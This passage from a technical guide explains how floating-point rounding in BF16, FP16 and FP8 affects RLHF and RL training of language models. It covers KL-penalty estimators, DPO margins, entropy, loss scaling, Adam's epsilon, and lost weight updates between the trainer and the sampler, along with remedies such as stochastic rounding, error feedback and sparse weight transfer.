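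Rounding makes the cancellation inexact in practice, because automatic differentiation computes the two terms separately and then adds them. At x = 20, both have magnitudes close to 485 million, where FP32 numbers are 32 apart, so the sum is a multiple of 32 instead of −20. Tang and Munos describe a safer form, which multiplies log π_θ by the log-ratio −x and treats the log-ratio as a constant in the backward pass. When weighted by r_t, this form has the same gradient and needs no exponential of x.

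### How rounding noise becomes a penalty

The following figures are arithmetic and apply to any kind of reward. Suppose the policy and the reference are identical, but rounding adds Gaussian noise to x with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.15, about the spread Hugging Face measured between FP32 and BF16 passes through the same weights. The average of k3 is then

e^(σ²/2) − 1 ≈ 0.011

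per token, or about 11 over 1,000 tokens. k2 gives almost the same result. k1 averages to zero, but its sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 4.7 if the errors are independent.

A mean of exactly zero is slightly unrealistic. As with the sampler and the trainer, rounding differences give the two models a positive KL divergence of about σ²/2, so k1 also averages about 0.011 on tokens drawn from the policy. Hugging Face's average gap of −0.0105 fits this prediction well, since its definition reverses the sign. The false penalty is therefore a real distance between two calculations, but it contains no information about what the policy has learned.

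When included in the reward, this distance acts as a hidden length penalty. With β = 0.04, it lowers a response's reward by 0.45 for every 1,000 tokens, nearly half the value of a correct answer in a task scored 0 or 1. If all the responses in a group have the same reward before the penalty, only the noise in k1 distinguishes them, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies that noise just as it magnifies tiny differences between reward scores.

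The same noise does less harm in the loss. The penalty's average does not affect the gradient, and errors that vary from batch to batch mostly average out. Constant errors pull the policy towards a rounded version of the reference model, which barely differs from the original.

An adaptive penalty is more vulnerable to rounding error than a fixed one. The RLHF Book describes the controller in the first RLHF paper on language models, which raised or lowered β by up to 2 percent per step to keep the divergence near a target. If the target is 6 and rounding alone produces a reading of 11, the controller raises β by 2 percent at every step, making it about seven times as large after 100 steps. The reading doesn't fall, because the policy didn't cause it. Most current recipes use a fixed β.

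A constant shift in the reference log-probabilities affects k1 much more than k3. If they are all 0.03 too low, k1 rises by 0.03 per token, or 30 over 1,000 tokens, while k3 rises by only 0.00045 per token. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that k3 corresponds to an "unnormalised" KL divergence, which also counts any difference between the two models' total probabilities. This extra term cancels most of the shift.

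### Large and small log-ratios

k3 is most sensitive to tokens that the policy has made much less likely. A token with x = 10 contributes e^10 − 11 ≈ 22,015, about 2,000 times the rounding noise from an entire 1,000-token response. In FP16 the exponential overflows just above x = 11. A policy should almost never sample such a token, because its probability must be below 1 in 22,000. But if the sampler and the trainer disagree, the sampler may choose a token often even though the trainer considers it almost impossible. The mismatch then enters the penalty through an exponential.

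Applying k3 to a whole response makes large values of x common, because x is then summed over all tokens. If the difference averages 0.01 per token, x reaches 10 after 1,000 tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators on whole responses in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. k3 made training unstable. With k1, the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the gradients kept growing, whereas k2 remained smooth.

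When x is small, k3 subtracts nearly equal numbers. For x = 0.01, the correct value is 0.00005. In BF16, e^0.01 rounds to 1.0078, and subtracting 1 and then 0.01 gives −0.0022, although k3 cannot be negative in exact arithmetic. Even in FP32, the error at x = 0.0001 can be twelve times the true value. Computing k3 as `expm1(x) − x` in FP32 fixes this, because the library function `expm1` computes e^x − 1 accurately for small x. k2 avoids the problem because it only squares x.

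### Which format the reference model should use

Whether the reference model rounds in the same way as the policy matters more than its absolute accuracy. If both models start with the same weights and use the same code, format and batches, their errors cancel exactly before the first update and partly cancel afterwards. The reference model needs no gradients or optimizer, so it can run in a lower-precision format or a separate inference engine, but either choice can lose some of this cancellation. An FP32 reference is more accurate, but using it with a BF16 policy may increase the false distance caused by rounding, for the same reason that improving only the trainer's precision can increase the training–inference mismatch.

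Two models that both nominally use BF16 can round differently. Suppose the policy has FP32 weights and runs under autocast, while the reference is stored entirely in BF16. Autocast does not convert the embedding layer, so the policy's residual stream starts in FP32 and stays in FP32 as each layer adds its output. The reference rounds the same sum to BF16 at every layer. Loading the reference in FP32 and running it under autocast removes this difference but doubles the memory for its weights. With LoRA, the trainer can avoid a second copy by disabling the adapter and using the base model as the reference.

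This advice is based on the arithmetic and on Hugging Face's comparison of two passes through one policy, in a run with a rule-computed reward. Hugging Face did not vary the format of a reference model. At the first step of a diagnostic run, the spread it measured was only 0.043, which would give a false penalty of about 0.9 over 1,000 tokens instead of 11.

### What clamping hides

Version 0.5 of the training library verl clamps x to between −20 and 20 before exponentiating, then clamps the resulting k3 to at most 10. The first clamp, which also protects importance ratios, rarely affects a healthy run. The second takes effect much sooner, because k3 reaches 10 at x ≈ 2.61, when the policy gives a token about one fourteenth of its reference probability.

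If k3 is in the loss, its gradient is zero beyond this point. The pull towards the reference strengthens until its weight reaches 12.6, then vanishes. A token with x = 10 adds 10 to the reported penalty instead of 22,015, and adds nothing to the gradient. The loss curve looks stable even though the penalty no longer acts on the tokens where policy and reference disagree most. These rare tokens supply much of k3's average gradient, so the clamp also biases that gradient.

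The clamps do not make FP16 safe either. At x = 15, the exponential overflows and the second clamp replaces infinity with 10. The loss is then finite, but the backward pass still produces NaN, as it does for an overflowed importance ratio. The program should convert the log-probabilities to FP32 before subtracting them, and ideally convert the logits to FP32 before log-softmax.

Recording the largest unclamped x and the fraction of clamped tokens also helps, because the clamped average shows neither. Changing the estimator is often better than raising the limit. The gradient of k2 grows only in proportion to x, so k2 doesn't need as tight a clamp. verl does not clamp k1 when it is used in the reward, a setting Shah and colleagues recommend because its gradient is correct.

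### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a reference model, but it trains on existing pairs of responses instead of sampling new ones. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes −log σ(βm), with the margin

m = [log π_θ(y_c) − log π_ref(y_c)] − [log π_θ(y_r) − log π_ref(y_r)],

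where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Each of the four terms is a sum over a whole response. The sums may be near −1,000, where BF16 numbers are 4 apart, while the margin is only 1 or 2.

| Response | Policy | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, exact | −998.6 | −1,000.1 | 1.5 |
| Chosen, in BF16 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Rejected, exact | −1,013.2 | −1,012.4 | −0.8 |
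| Rejected, in BF16 | −1,012 | −1,012 | 0 |

The true margin is 2.3, but the margin computed in BF16 is zero. Rounding can also enlarge a margin. BF16 rounds −997.9 to −996 and −998.1 to −1,000, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 4.

The effect of rounding on training depends on response length. Rounding four sums of this size gives the margin a typical error of 2.3. With β = 0.1, that changes a pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−βm), by less than 0.06. For longer responses with sums near −5,000, the spacing is 32 and the typical error is 18, enough to move the weight from 0.5 to 0.14 or 0.86. Rounding distorts the reported accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, even for short responses, because many small margins become zero or change sign.

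A safe calculation keeps the numbers small and uses FP32 throughout:

1. Convert both models' logits to FP32, apply log-softmax and take the value for each response token.
2. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's, token by token.
3. Select the response tokens and add up their differences.
4. Subtract the rejected total from the chosen total, multiply by β and apply `logsigmoid`.

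In FP32, adding first and subtracting afterwards is also accurate enough, since representable numbers near 1,000 are only 0.00006 apart. The order matters more if any part of the calculation runs in 16 bits.

Summing log-probabilities in FP32 cannot remove noise from the earlier layers. Ke and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.036 per token between two BF16 programs. If the log-ratio has an independent error of that size at each token, the margin between two 1,000-token responses is off by about 1.6. Many programs compute the reference log-probabilities once and save them. If they use a different format or engine from the one that runs the policy, each pair keeps the same error in every epoch, and some pairs look partly learned from the start. A simple test is to compute the loss before the first update, when the policy and reference are identical. Every margin should be zero and every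 loss should be ln 2, about 0.693.

These DPO figures are arithmetic. They show what happens if a program stores its sums in BF16, not how many libraries do.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy curves

Some trainers add a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective so that it keeps exploring, and many others plot entropy to see whether the policy is becoming too deterministic. Errors in the logits affect both uses. Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability and have logits of 20.06 and 17.07. BF16 rounds these to 20 and 17.125, which raises the entropy from 0.192 to 0.208 even though the policy has not changed.

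verl calculates entropy from the logits. The usual formula, log Σ_v exp(z(v)) − Σ_v π(v) z(v), subtracts two numbers close to the largest logit. With logits near 20, BF16 can return only multiples of 0.125, so an entropy of 0.05 may come out as zero or even negative. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others first makes both terms small, and FP32 removes most of the remaining error. Excluded tokens still need the separate precaution against NaN.

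Unlikely tokens matter more to entropy than to most other quantities. If 150,000 tokens each have a probability of 10⁻⁷, they hold only 1.5 percent of the total probability but add 0.24 to the entropy. Once a BF16 running total reaches 0.5, rounding discards each of these tokens' contributions. An entropy bonus computed from BF16 probabilities also has no gradient where the top probability rounds to 1.

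Some programs estimate entropy with less computation by averaging −log π_θ(y_t) over the sampled tokens. Because these tokens come from the sampler's distribution μ, the average is the entropy of μ plus KL(μ ‖ π_θ). The KL term is negligible at Ke and colleagues' figure of 0.00065 per token. But in a run that is about to collapse, the mismatch between μ and π_θ can grow until the estimate rises even though the entropy of neither distribution has increased. Summing over the trainer's full vocabulary at each position avoids this error.

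## Updating the weights and copying them to the sampler

The trainer combines the reward, the importance ratio and the KL penalty in the loss, then differentiates it to get a gradient for every weight. Even if the loss is correct, the policy may not change, because a small gradient can underflow, Adam can shrink it to almost zero, or rounding can remove the resulting weight change before it reaches the sampler. Rounding removes the most. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, fewer than 1% of the sampler's weights change after each update.

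### Loss scaling

A gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero in FP16 but not in BF16, so FP16 training relies on loss scaling. The trainer multiplies the loss by a factor S before the backward pass, and by the chain rule every gradient is also multiplied by S. With S = 65,536, the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.00066, well within FP16's normal range. The trainer then converts the scaled gradient to FP32 and divides by S to recover 10⁻⁸.

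Narang and colleagues found that an image detector diverged when trained in FP16 without scaling but matched FP32 with a factor of only S = 8. Their other networks used factors of up to about 32,000 or needed none. They recommend dividing the gradients by S before any other step that uses them, such as gradient clipping, which limits the gradient norm. If the trainer clipped to a norm of 1 first, with S = 65,536, a true norm of 0.5 would be scaled to 32,768, clipped to 1, and then divided down to about 0.000015.

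The factor also has an upper limit. With S = 65,536, a gradient of 1 becomes 65,536, just above FP16's largest value, and overflows. An infinite gradient would permanently damage the weights, so trainers adjust S as they go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Multiply the loss by S, for example 32,768, and compute the gradients.
2. Divide the gradients by S.
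3. Check them for infinities and NaN.
4. If there are any, skip the weight update and reduce S.
5. After a set number of steps without overflow, increase S.

An occasional skipped step does little harm in supervised training, but in RLHF it discards a batch of responses that the sampler may have spent minutes generating. Reducing S helps only if scaling caused the overflow. If an importance ratio makes the loss NaN, the loss is NaN at any S. A program that halves S after each skipped step would then reduce it from 65,536 to 1 in 16 steps without updating the weights.

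When a model is trained on several machines, an overflow on one must make all of them skip the update. If every machine holds a full set of gradients and they average them, this happens automatically, because an infinity on one machine makes the average infinite for all. But if each machine holds the gradients for only part of the model, one can overflow while the others don't. If that machine skipped the update alone, its part of the model would fall one step behind the rest. The machines therefore exchange an overflow flag before any of them updates. The averaging can itself overflow. For example, 64 scaled gradients of 2,000 add up to 128,000, which is too large for FP16. The program can avoid this by dividing before adding or by summing in FP32.

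### Adam's stabilising constant

A gradient that survives the backward pass can still have almost no effect. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It corrects both for having started at zero, which gives m̂ and v̂, and changes the weight by

Δw = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This ε is unrelated to PPO's clipping limit, which uses the same letter. If the gradient stays at g, then m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the step has size η|g| / (|g| + ε). The table gives this size as a fraction of the learning rate.

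| Gradient size | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 |

When gradients are much larger than ε, Adam's step is close to η regardless of their size. Below ε, the step shrinks in proportion to the gradient. This shrinkage triggers no error message, and it doesn't affect the reported gradient norm because the trainer computes the norm before Adam's division.

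*MiniMax-M1* reports gradients from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴, in a run that combined rule-checked rewards with reward models. With verl's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the steps for most weights would have been less than a millionth of the learning rate. The paper says the default optimizer settings can prevent convergence, and it uses ε = 10⁻¹⁵ instead. It also lowers β₂, the decay rate of v, from 0.999 to 0.95, because gradients from successive steps were only weakly correlated. This makes v reflect roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000. The paper does not separate the effects of the two changes.

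Ordinary loss scaling would also fail on gradients this small. A factor of 65,536 raises 10⁻¹⁴ to only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still rounds to zero in FP16. No single factor could preserve the whole range, because the largest gradient is 10¹³ times the smallest, while FP16's largest number is only about 10¹² times its smallest positive number.

The effect of ε depends on the model and on how the program averages the loss. Dividing the loss by a million tokens makes every gradient a million times smaller, which has little effect on Adam's updates until the gradients approach ε. In the small language models of *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), raising ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ changed the loss by less than 0.07. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ increased the loss by 0.10 in a narrow model and 0.30 in a model four times as wide.

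*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) compares three remedies in supervised training: a constant ε of 10⁻¹⁵, a separate ε for each layer, and Adam-atan2, which replaces the division with an arctangent and needs no ε. All three improved on a default of 10⁻⁹ by similar amounts. But ε can also be too small. FP32 rounds the square of a gradient below about 10⁻²³ to zero, which leaves only ε in the denominator. A gradient of 10⁻²³ would then produce a step ten million times the learning rate with ε = 10⁻³⁰, but a negligible step with ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

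### Two versions of Adam in early RLHF

In 2023, researchers reproducing OpenAI's original RLHF code found that the same ε had different effects in two libraries. OpenAI had used TensorFlow, and the reproduction used PyTorch. As Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* explains, PyTorch adds ε after correcting v for its start at zero, while TensorFlow adds it before the correction. Rewriting both formulas in the same form shows that PyTorch's constant is in effect

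ε √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

at step t, while TensorFlow's is ε throughout. With β₂ = 0.999, PyTorch's effective constant is 32 times smaller at the first step and approaches TensorFlow's over a few thousand steps. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and a first gradient of the same size, PyTorch's step is half the learning rate and TensorFlow's is 3 percent of it.

To measure the effect, the researchers replayed queries, responses and rewards recorded from OpenAI's code. After two epochs, 2.0 percent of importance ratios were clipped with PyTorch's Adam, compared with 0.46 percent with TensorFlow's. The approximate KL divergence was six times as large with PyTorch's Adam, and the largest ratio was 1.81 rather than 1.23. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch brought the results close to TensorFlow's, which confirmed that the formula caused the difference.

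The small GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either formula. GPT-2 XL made much larger early updates with PyTorch's formula, and in one run its KL divergence reached 17.5, a sign of over-optimisation. These runs used a learned reward model, so they are direct evidence about RLHF. They also show that lowering ε does not always help. A large ε had kept the early steps small, so lowering it may require a lower learning rate or a gradual warm-up.

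### Updates that disappear in BF16 weights

Suppose a weight of 0.1 receives an update of 10⁻⁶ at every step, always in the same direction. BF16 numbers near 0.1 are 0.000488 apart, so an update must exceed half that gap, 0.000244, to change the stored value. If the optimizer updates a BF16 weight directly, every addition rounds back to the starting value. An FP32 master weight accumulates the updates, and its BF16 copy first changes after about 244 steps.

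| Steps | Change in the FP32 master | Change in its BF16 copy | Change in a weight updated in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000100 | 0 | 0 |
| 245 | 0.000245 | 0.000488 | 0 |
| 488 | 0.000488 | 0.000488 | 0 |
| 733 | 0.000733 | 0.000977 | 0 |

Papers often approximate half a spacing as |w|/256, where w is the weight. This can be up to twice the true value. For a weight of 0.1, it gives 391 steps instead of 244.

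Most weights in a language model are too large for a single update to change their BF16 value. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than many RLHF runs use, a typical update can change only weights below about 0.0008, and 95 to 98 percent of the weights were larger.

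Adam's occasional larger steps do not change this much. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can never exceed

η √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)),

where β₁ is the decay rate of m. With β₁ = 0.9, the bound is 10η for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.4η for β₂ = 0.95. Steps near the bound require a long period of tiny gradients followed by sudden large ones. Even a sequence designed to produce this reached only 6.6η. Weight decay, which AdamW applies by shrinking each weight slightly at every step, has no effect at all in pure BF16. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁶, it changes a weight by one part in a hundred million, far below the spacing at any magnitude.

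*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls FP32 master weights essential for reinforcement learning, though it accepts BF16-only training for short supervised runs with high learning rates. The master copy takes four more bytes of memory per weight.

Zamirai and colleagues studied two ways to train without a 32-bit copy of the weights. One is stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight update up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The other is Kahan summation, which keeps a second 16-bit number for each weight to store what the last addition rounded away. The optimizer adds this number to the next update. With Adam, Kahan summation needs 8 bytes per weight for the weights and optimizer state, compared with 12 in full FP32 and 14 in mixed precision.

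Kahan summation can also fail to update some weights at the learning rates used in RLHF. A weight of 0.3 does not move until the stored remainder reaches almost 0.001. But BF16 numbers just above 0.0005 are 0.0000038 apart, so once the remainder reaches about 0.0005, further updates of 10⁻⁶ no longer change it. At η = 10⁻⁶, weights above 0.25 would therefore stay fixed. Few weight-matrix entries are that large, but the scale factors in normalisation layers often are.

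### Updates that wait in the FP32 weights

The sampler doesn't use the FP32 master weights, which preserve the updates. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined six open-source training frameworks, including verl and TRL, and found that all six round the master weights to the nearest BF16 values before sending them to the sampler. With Qwen3-1.7B and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the sampler's weights changed at each step.

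Others have measured nearly the same share. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1 percent of weights changed per step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even though about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in five ways, including GRPO and an asynchronous variant. In every case, over 99 percent of the FP32 master weights changed per step, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of their BF16 copies did. In the GRPO run, 2.4 percent of the weights changed when the copy was in FP16 and 0.07 percent when it was in FP8.

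These shares depend on the learning rate, the size of the weights and the number format. The reward affects them only through the direction and consistency of the updates, so the shares should be similar with a learned reward model. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite earlier work that found comparable sparsity in PPO-based RLHF.

Weight changes that are each too small to survive rounding to BF16 can still matter together. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate in the direction set by its gradient. Gao and Gao tested the effect on 64 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. After one step, a sampler with FP32 weights went from solving 17 percent of the puzzles to 84 percent. A sampler with weights rounded to BF16 still solved only 19 percent after three steps. The large FP32 jump from one small update probably reflects a change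 in how the model presents or finishes its answers more than better logic.

Gao and Gao estimate that the sampler's policy lags the optimizer by 50 to 150 steps. The delay should grow as the learning rate falls. At 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate in the schedule that *Beyond Precision* recommends, it would take about 2,440 steps for the rounded value of a 0.1 weight to change.

The copies lag behind the master weights more consistently at the beginning of a run than at the end. Models usually come in BF16, so the master weights start exactly on representable values, and each must change by half the spacing between BF16 values before its copy changes. The copy then jumps ahead of the master, as the table above shows at 245 steps. In a very long run, copies would be ahead about as often as behind. But Gao and Gao's runs mostly lasted 150 steps. At 0.5 percent per step, at most three quarters of the weights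 could have changed at least once, and the true share is much lower because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth step of Hu and colleagues' GRPO run, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed before.

### Why the usual checks miss the lag

Gao and Gao distinguish two probability ratios:

visible ratio = π_trainer(y_t) / π_sampler(y_t),

hidden ratio = π_master(y_t) / π_served(y_t).

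The visible ratio compares the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler compute. A trainer that uses BF16 arithmetic rounds the master weights before every matrix multiplication, so it uses the same rounded weights as the sampler. The visible ratio therefore stays near 1 however far the master weights have moved. The hidden ratio compares the unrounded master weights with the sampler's rounded copy, and ordinary training software does not compute it.

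In Gao and Gao's runs, the average size of the visible log-ratio stayed near 0.01 per token. The hidden log-ratio grew from almost zero to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics and about 0.45 on the islander puzzles. PPO's clipping and the importance-weight corrections all use the visible ratio, so they do not account for the hidden one.

The sampler generates responses with the same rounded weights that a BF16 trainer differentiates, so the hidden ratio does not mean that the gradient is wrong. The problem is that feedback is delayed. While a served weight does not change, the trainer keeps adding updates to its master copy, which can pass the best value before the sampler's responses show any effect. This is a plausible reason for the instability described below, but Gao and Gao did not test it separately from the lag.

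### Stochastic rounding and error feedback

Gao and Gao propose Fair Cast, which changes how the trainer rounds the weights for the sampler and which copy of the weights it uses to compute the loss. The method offers two rounding rules.

Suppose a master weight θ lies between neighbouring BF16 values a and a + u. Stochastic rounding exports a + u with probability (θ − a)/u and a otherwise, so the average export is exactly θ. For the example weight near 0.1, one update of 10⁻⁶ moves the master by 1/488 of the spacing, so the served weight has a 1 in 488 chance of moving up. Any single weight is unlikely to move, but the average movement over billions of weights is correct from the first step.

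An FP32 number has 16 more fraction bits than a BF16 number, and these extra bits record how far the weight lies between its two BF16 neighbours. The implementation adds a random 16-bit number to the extra bits and then drops them. The closer the weight is to its upper neighbour, the more likely the addition is to carry into the remaining bits.

Error feedback uses no random numbers. It keeps a residual r for each weight, which records the rounding error so far and enters the next export:

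q_t = round(θ_t + r_{t−1}),  r_t = θ_t + r_{t−1} − q_t.

The table shows a master weight that stays above a BF16 value by 0.4 of the spacing between that value and the next. All numbers are in units of that spacing.

| Export | Master plus old residual | Exported value | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

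The served weight is at the upper value in two exports out of five, so it averages exactly 0.4. Rounding to nearest would have exported 0 every time. The residuals never exceed half a spacing, so the accumulated error stays bounded.

Both rules can leave a served weight up to a full spacing from its master weight, while rounding to nearest leaves it at most half a spacing away. Their errors do less damage because they are not consistently in the same direction from step to step. The average policy can still differ slightly from the master's because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

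On an H100 processor, exporting the 1.7 billion weights took 4 milliseconds with rounding to nearest, 22 with stochastic rounding and about 38 with error feedback. These times are all small next to a training step, which took 31 to 130 seconds. Error feedback also needs 6.9 gigabytes to store the residuals.

### Why the loss needs the served copy

Changing the rounding only in the export makes training worse. The sampler then uses weights rounded at random or with a residual, while the trainer's BF16 arithmetic still rounds the master weights to nearest. Many weights differ by a full spacing between the sampler and the trainer, which adds noise to the visible ratio.

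Gao and Gao tested this combination. With error feedback, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. With stochastic rounding, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 61 to 13 percent within 19 steps, and the model began repeating the same formatting command. PPO clipped more tokens as the share of weights that flipped at each export rose. Eventually every response in every group was wrong, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

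Fair Cast therefore gives the trainer the exact BF16 copy of the weights that it sent to the sampler. The trainer runs its forward pass and computes the gradient with this copy, then applies the update to the FP32 master weights as if rounding had not happened, a method called a straight-through estimator. Using this copy without changing the rounding rule made little difference, as expected, because a BF16 trainer already rounds to the same values.

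A program that saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass must keep the served copy in place until that pass ends. Otherwise the recomputed values come from a different rounding of the master weights. Gao and Gao's main runs had this small inconsistency, but a corrected version gave similar results on two tasks. Machines that share the training must also all use the same randomly rounded copy.

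### How much the new rounding helped

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with rounding to nearest in 25 matched pairs of runs, with the same random seed within each pair. All the tasks had rule-checked rewards. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3 models on some of the tasks.

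| Task | Model size | Pairs | Nearest | Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 1.7B | 3 | 33 | 57 |
| Islander puzzles | 0.6B | 1 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
| Islander puzzles, Muon optimizer | 1.7B | 2 | 90.7 | 98.8 |
| Islander puzzles | 4B | 1 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.6B | 3 | 71.3 | 76.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.6B | 3 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7B | 1 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
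| Python programming (MBPP+) | 1.7B | 4 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| List functions | 1.7B | 1 | 66.8 | 52.3 |

In Zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person lives in which house. With rounding to nearest, all three runs reached about 57 percent and then collapsed as responses grew to the 2,048-token limit. A penalty for truncated responses did not prevent this. Three of the four Fair Cast runs finished between 62 and 70 percent, close to the 69 percent of a run with an FP32 sampler. The fourth, a repeat of an earlier seed, remained stable for 130 steps and then fell to 34 percent.

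The average gain depends heavily on this one task. Judging from the published figures, the three zebra pairs account for more than half of the total gain, and the other 22 pairs average about 2.5 points. The 6.1-point average also appears to use the successful run of the repeated seed. Using the failed repeat instead would lower the average to about 5 points.

Rounding hinders Muon, an optimizer that makes updates of nearly equal size for all the weights in a matrix, more than it hinders Adam, because almost none of Muon's updates are large enough to change a BF16 value. With rounding to nearest, the islander accuracy under Muon rose only from 12 to 22 percent in the first 19 steps, while Fair Cast reached 79 percent. On the game of Nim, Fair Cast scored 10 to 30 points higher than rounding to nearest for the first 100 steps, but the two methods ended with about the same score. Rounding to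 nearest often slows training without changing the final result.

Raising the learning rate is a simpler way to get updates past the rounding threshold, and it recovered part of the lost speed. But two mathematics runs that used rounding to nearest collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. An FP16 sampler makes the threshold eight times smaller but does not remove it.

The evidence is limited because no model had more than 4 billion parameters, all the experiments used one training program, and many settings were run with only one seed. The standard error of a difference between two runs is about 3 points with 512 test problems and 6 with 128, so several of the small gains could be due to chance. The two methods were indistinguishable on a mixture-of-experts model and an older Qwen model.

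Fair Cast did clearly worse than rounding to nearest on one task, the list-function problems, which ask the model to infer a rule from examples. Under Fair Cast, the policy had stopped explaining its reasoning by step 29 and gave bare answers about 13 characters long, and its accuracy levelled off at 52 percent. With rounding to nearest, it kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 67 percent, apparently because the served weights responded slowly to updates, which kept the policy from committing too early to a shortcut.

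Gao and Gao restored the delay deliberately by exporting a running average of the master weights,

m_t = (1 − α)m_{t−1} + αθ_t,

which trails the master by roughly 1/α steps. With α = 0.05, a delay of about 20 steps, accuracy reached 71 percent on both seeds, better than rounding to nearest. With α = 0.01 it was 67 percent. The paper's conclusion refers to two settings in which removing the lag did harm, but its results describe only this one, and it offers no way to predict which tasks need smoothing. This matters for RLHF, where a policy that responds faster may also exploit a flawed reward model sooner. No one has tested Fair Cast with a learned reward.

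### The saved checkpoint can be a different model

With rounding to nearest, the saved FP32 weights contain changes that the sampler never used. Because these changes never affected a response, the reward could not correct any that were harmful. Gao and Gao converted saved master weights to several formats and tested each version on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, and Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number by arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

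| Format of the converted weights | HumanEval+, nearest | Countdown, nearest | HumanEval+, Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 64.6 |
| FP16 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 62.2 |
| FP8, converted from BF16 | 60.4 | 20.3 | 61.0 |
| FP8, converted from FP16 | 28.1 | 10.2 | 61.0 |

Converting the weights to FP16 gave a worse model than converting them to BF16, even though FP16 is more precise. Converting to BF16 discards the untested changes and reproduces the model that the sampler used in training. FP16 keeps many of those changes, and the FP16 version of the HumanEval+ model wrote responses averaging 1,679 tokens instead of 344. FP8 is coarser than either format, but its result depends on whether the weights were first converted to BF16 or FP16.

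The gap between the master and served copies is large in only some runs, and it can grow and shrink during training. With rounding to nearest, five of nine runs had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, but only two had one that large at the end. With Fair Cast, the gap never exceeded 3 points in 12 runs.

After ordinary training, the safe choice is to evaluate and release the BF16 copy. Anyone who wants to release an FP16 version or continue training from the FP32 weights should test those weights first, because the accuracy curve from training does not apply to them.

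### Sending only the weights that change

The rounding that delays the sampler also reduces the amount of data needed to update it. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run in which sending 62 gigabytes of BF16 weights to distant samplers over the internet took an average of 14 minutes. Their method, PULSE, compares each BF16 copy with the previous one and sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. It sends new values rather than differences because repeatedly adding differences could introduce new rounding errors. The sampler's weights are therefore bit-for-bit the same as if it had received a full copy.

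In a live test over the public internet, PULSE sent about 108 megabytes per update for a 7-billion-parameter model instead of 14 gigabytes, and accuracy on rule-checked mathematics and programming tasks rose steadily. Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and reduced the data sent by a factor of 60 to 101 after compression. Over 500 steps, their reward curve was almost identical to the curve from a run that sent full copies.

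A second version of PULSE reduces the traffic between trainers that work separately for several steps and then combine their weight changes. Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and keeps the rest in an FP32 buffer to add to the next round, which is another use of error feedback. This method sent 4 to 5 percent of the values and matched the accuracy of sending everything, although some runs learned more slowly at first while the buffered changes built up.

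Both teams rightly call the transfer of weights to the sampler lossless, since it adds no error beyond the rounding. Gao and Gao object that the rounding itself keeps useful updates from reaching the sampler. The successful PULSE runs show that training can succeed despite this, at least at somewhat higher learning rates, where updates cross the rounding threshold sooner, but they do not show how much a more current sampler would have helped.

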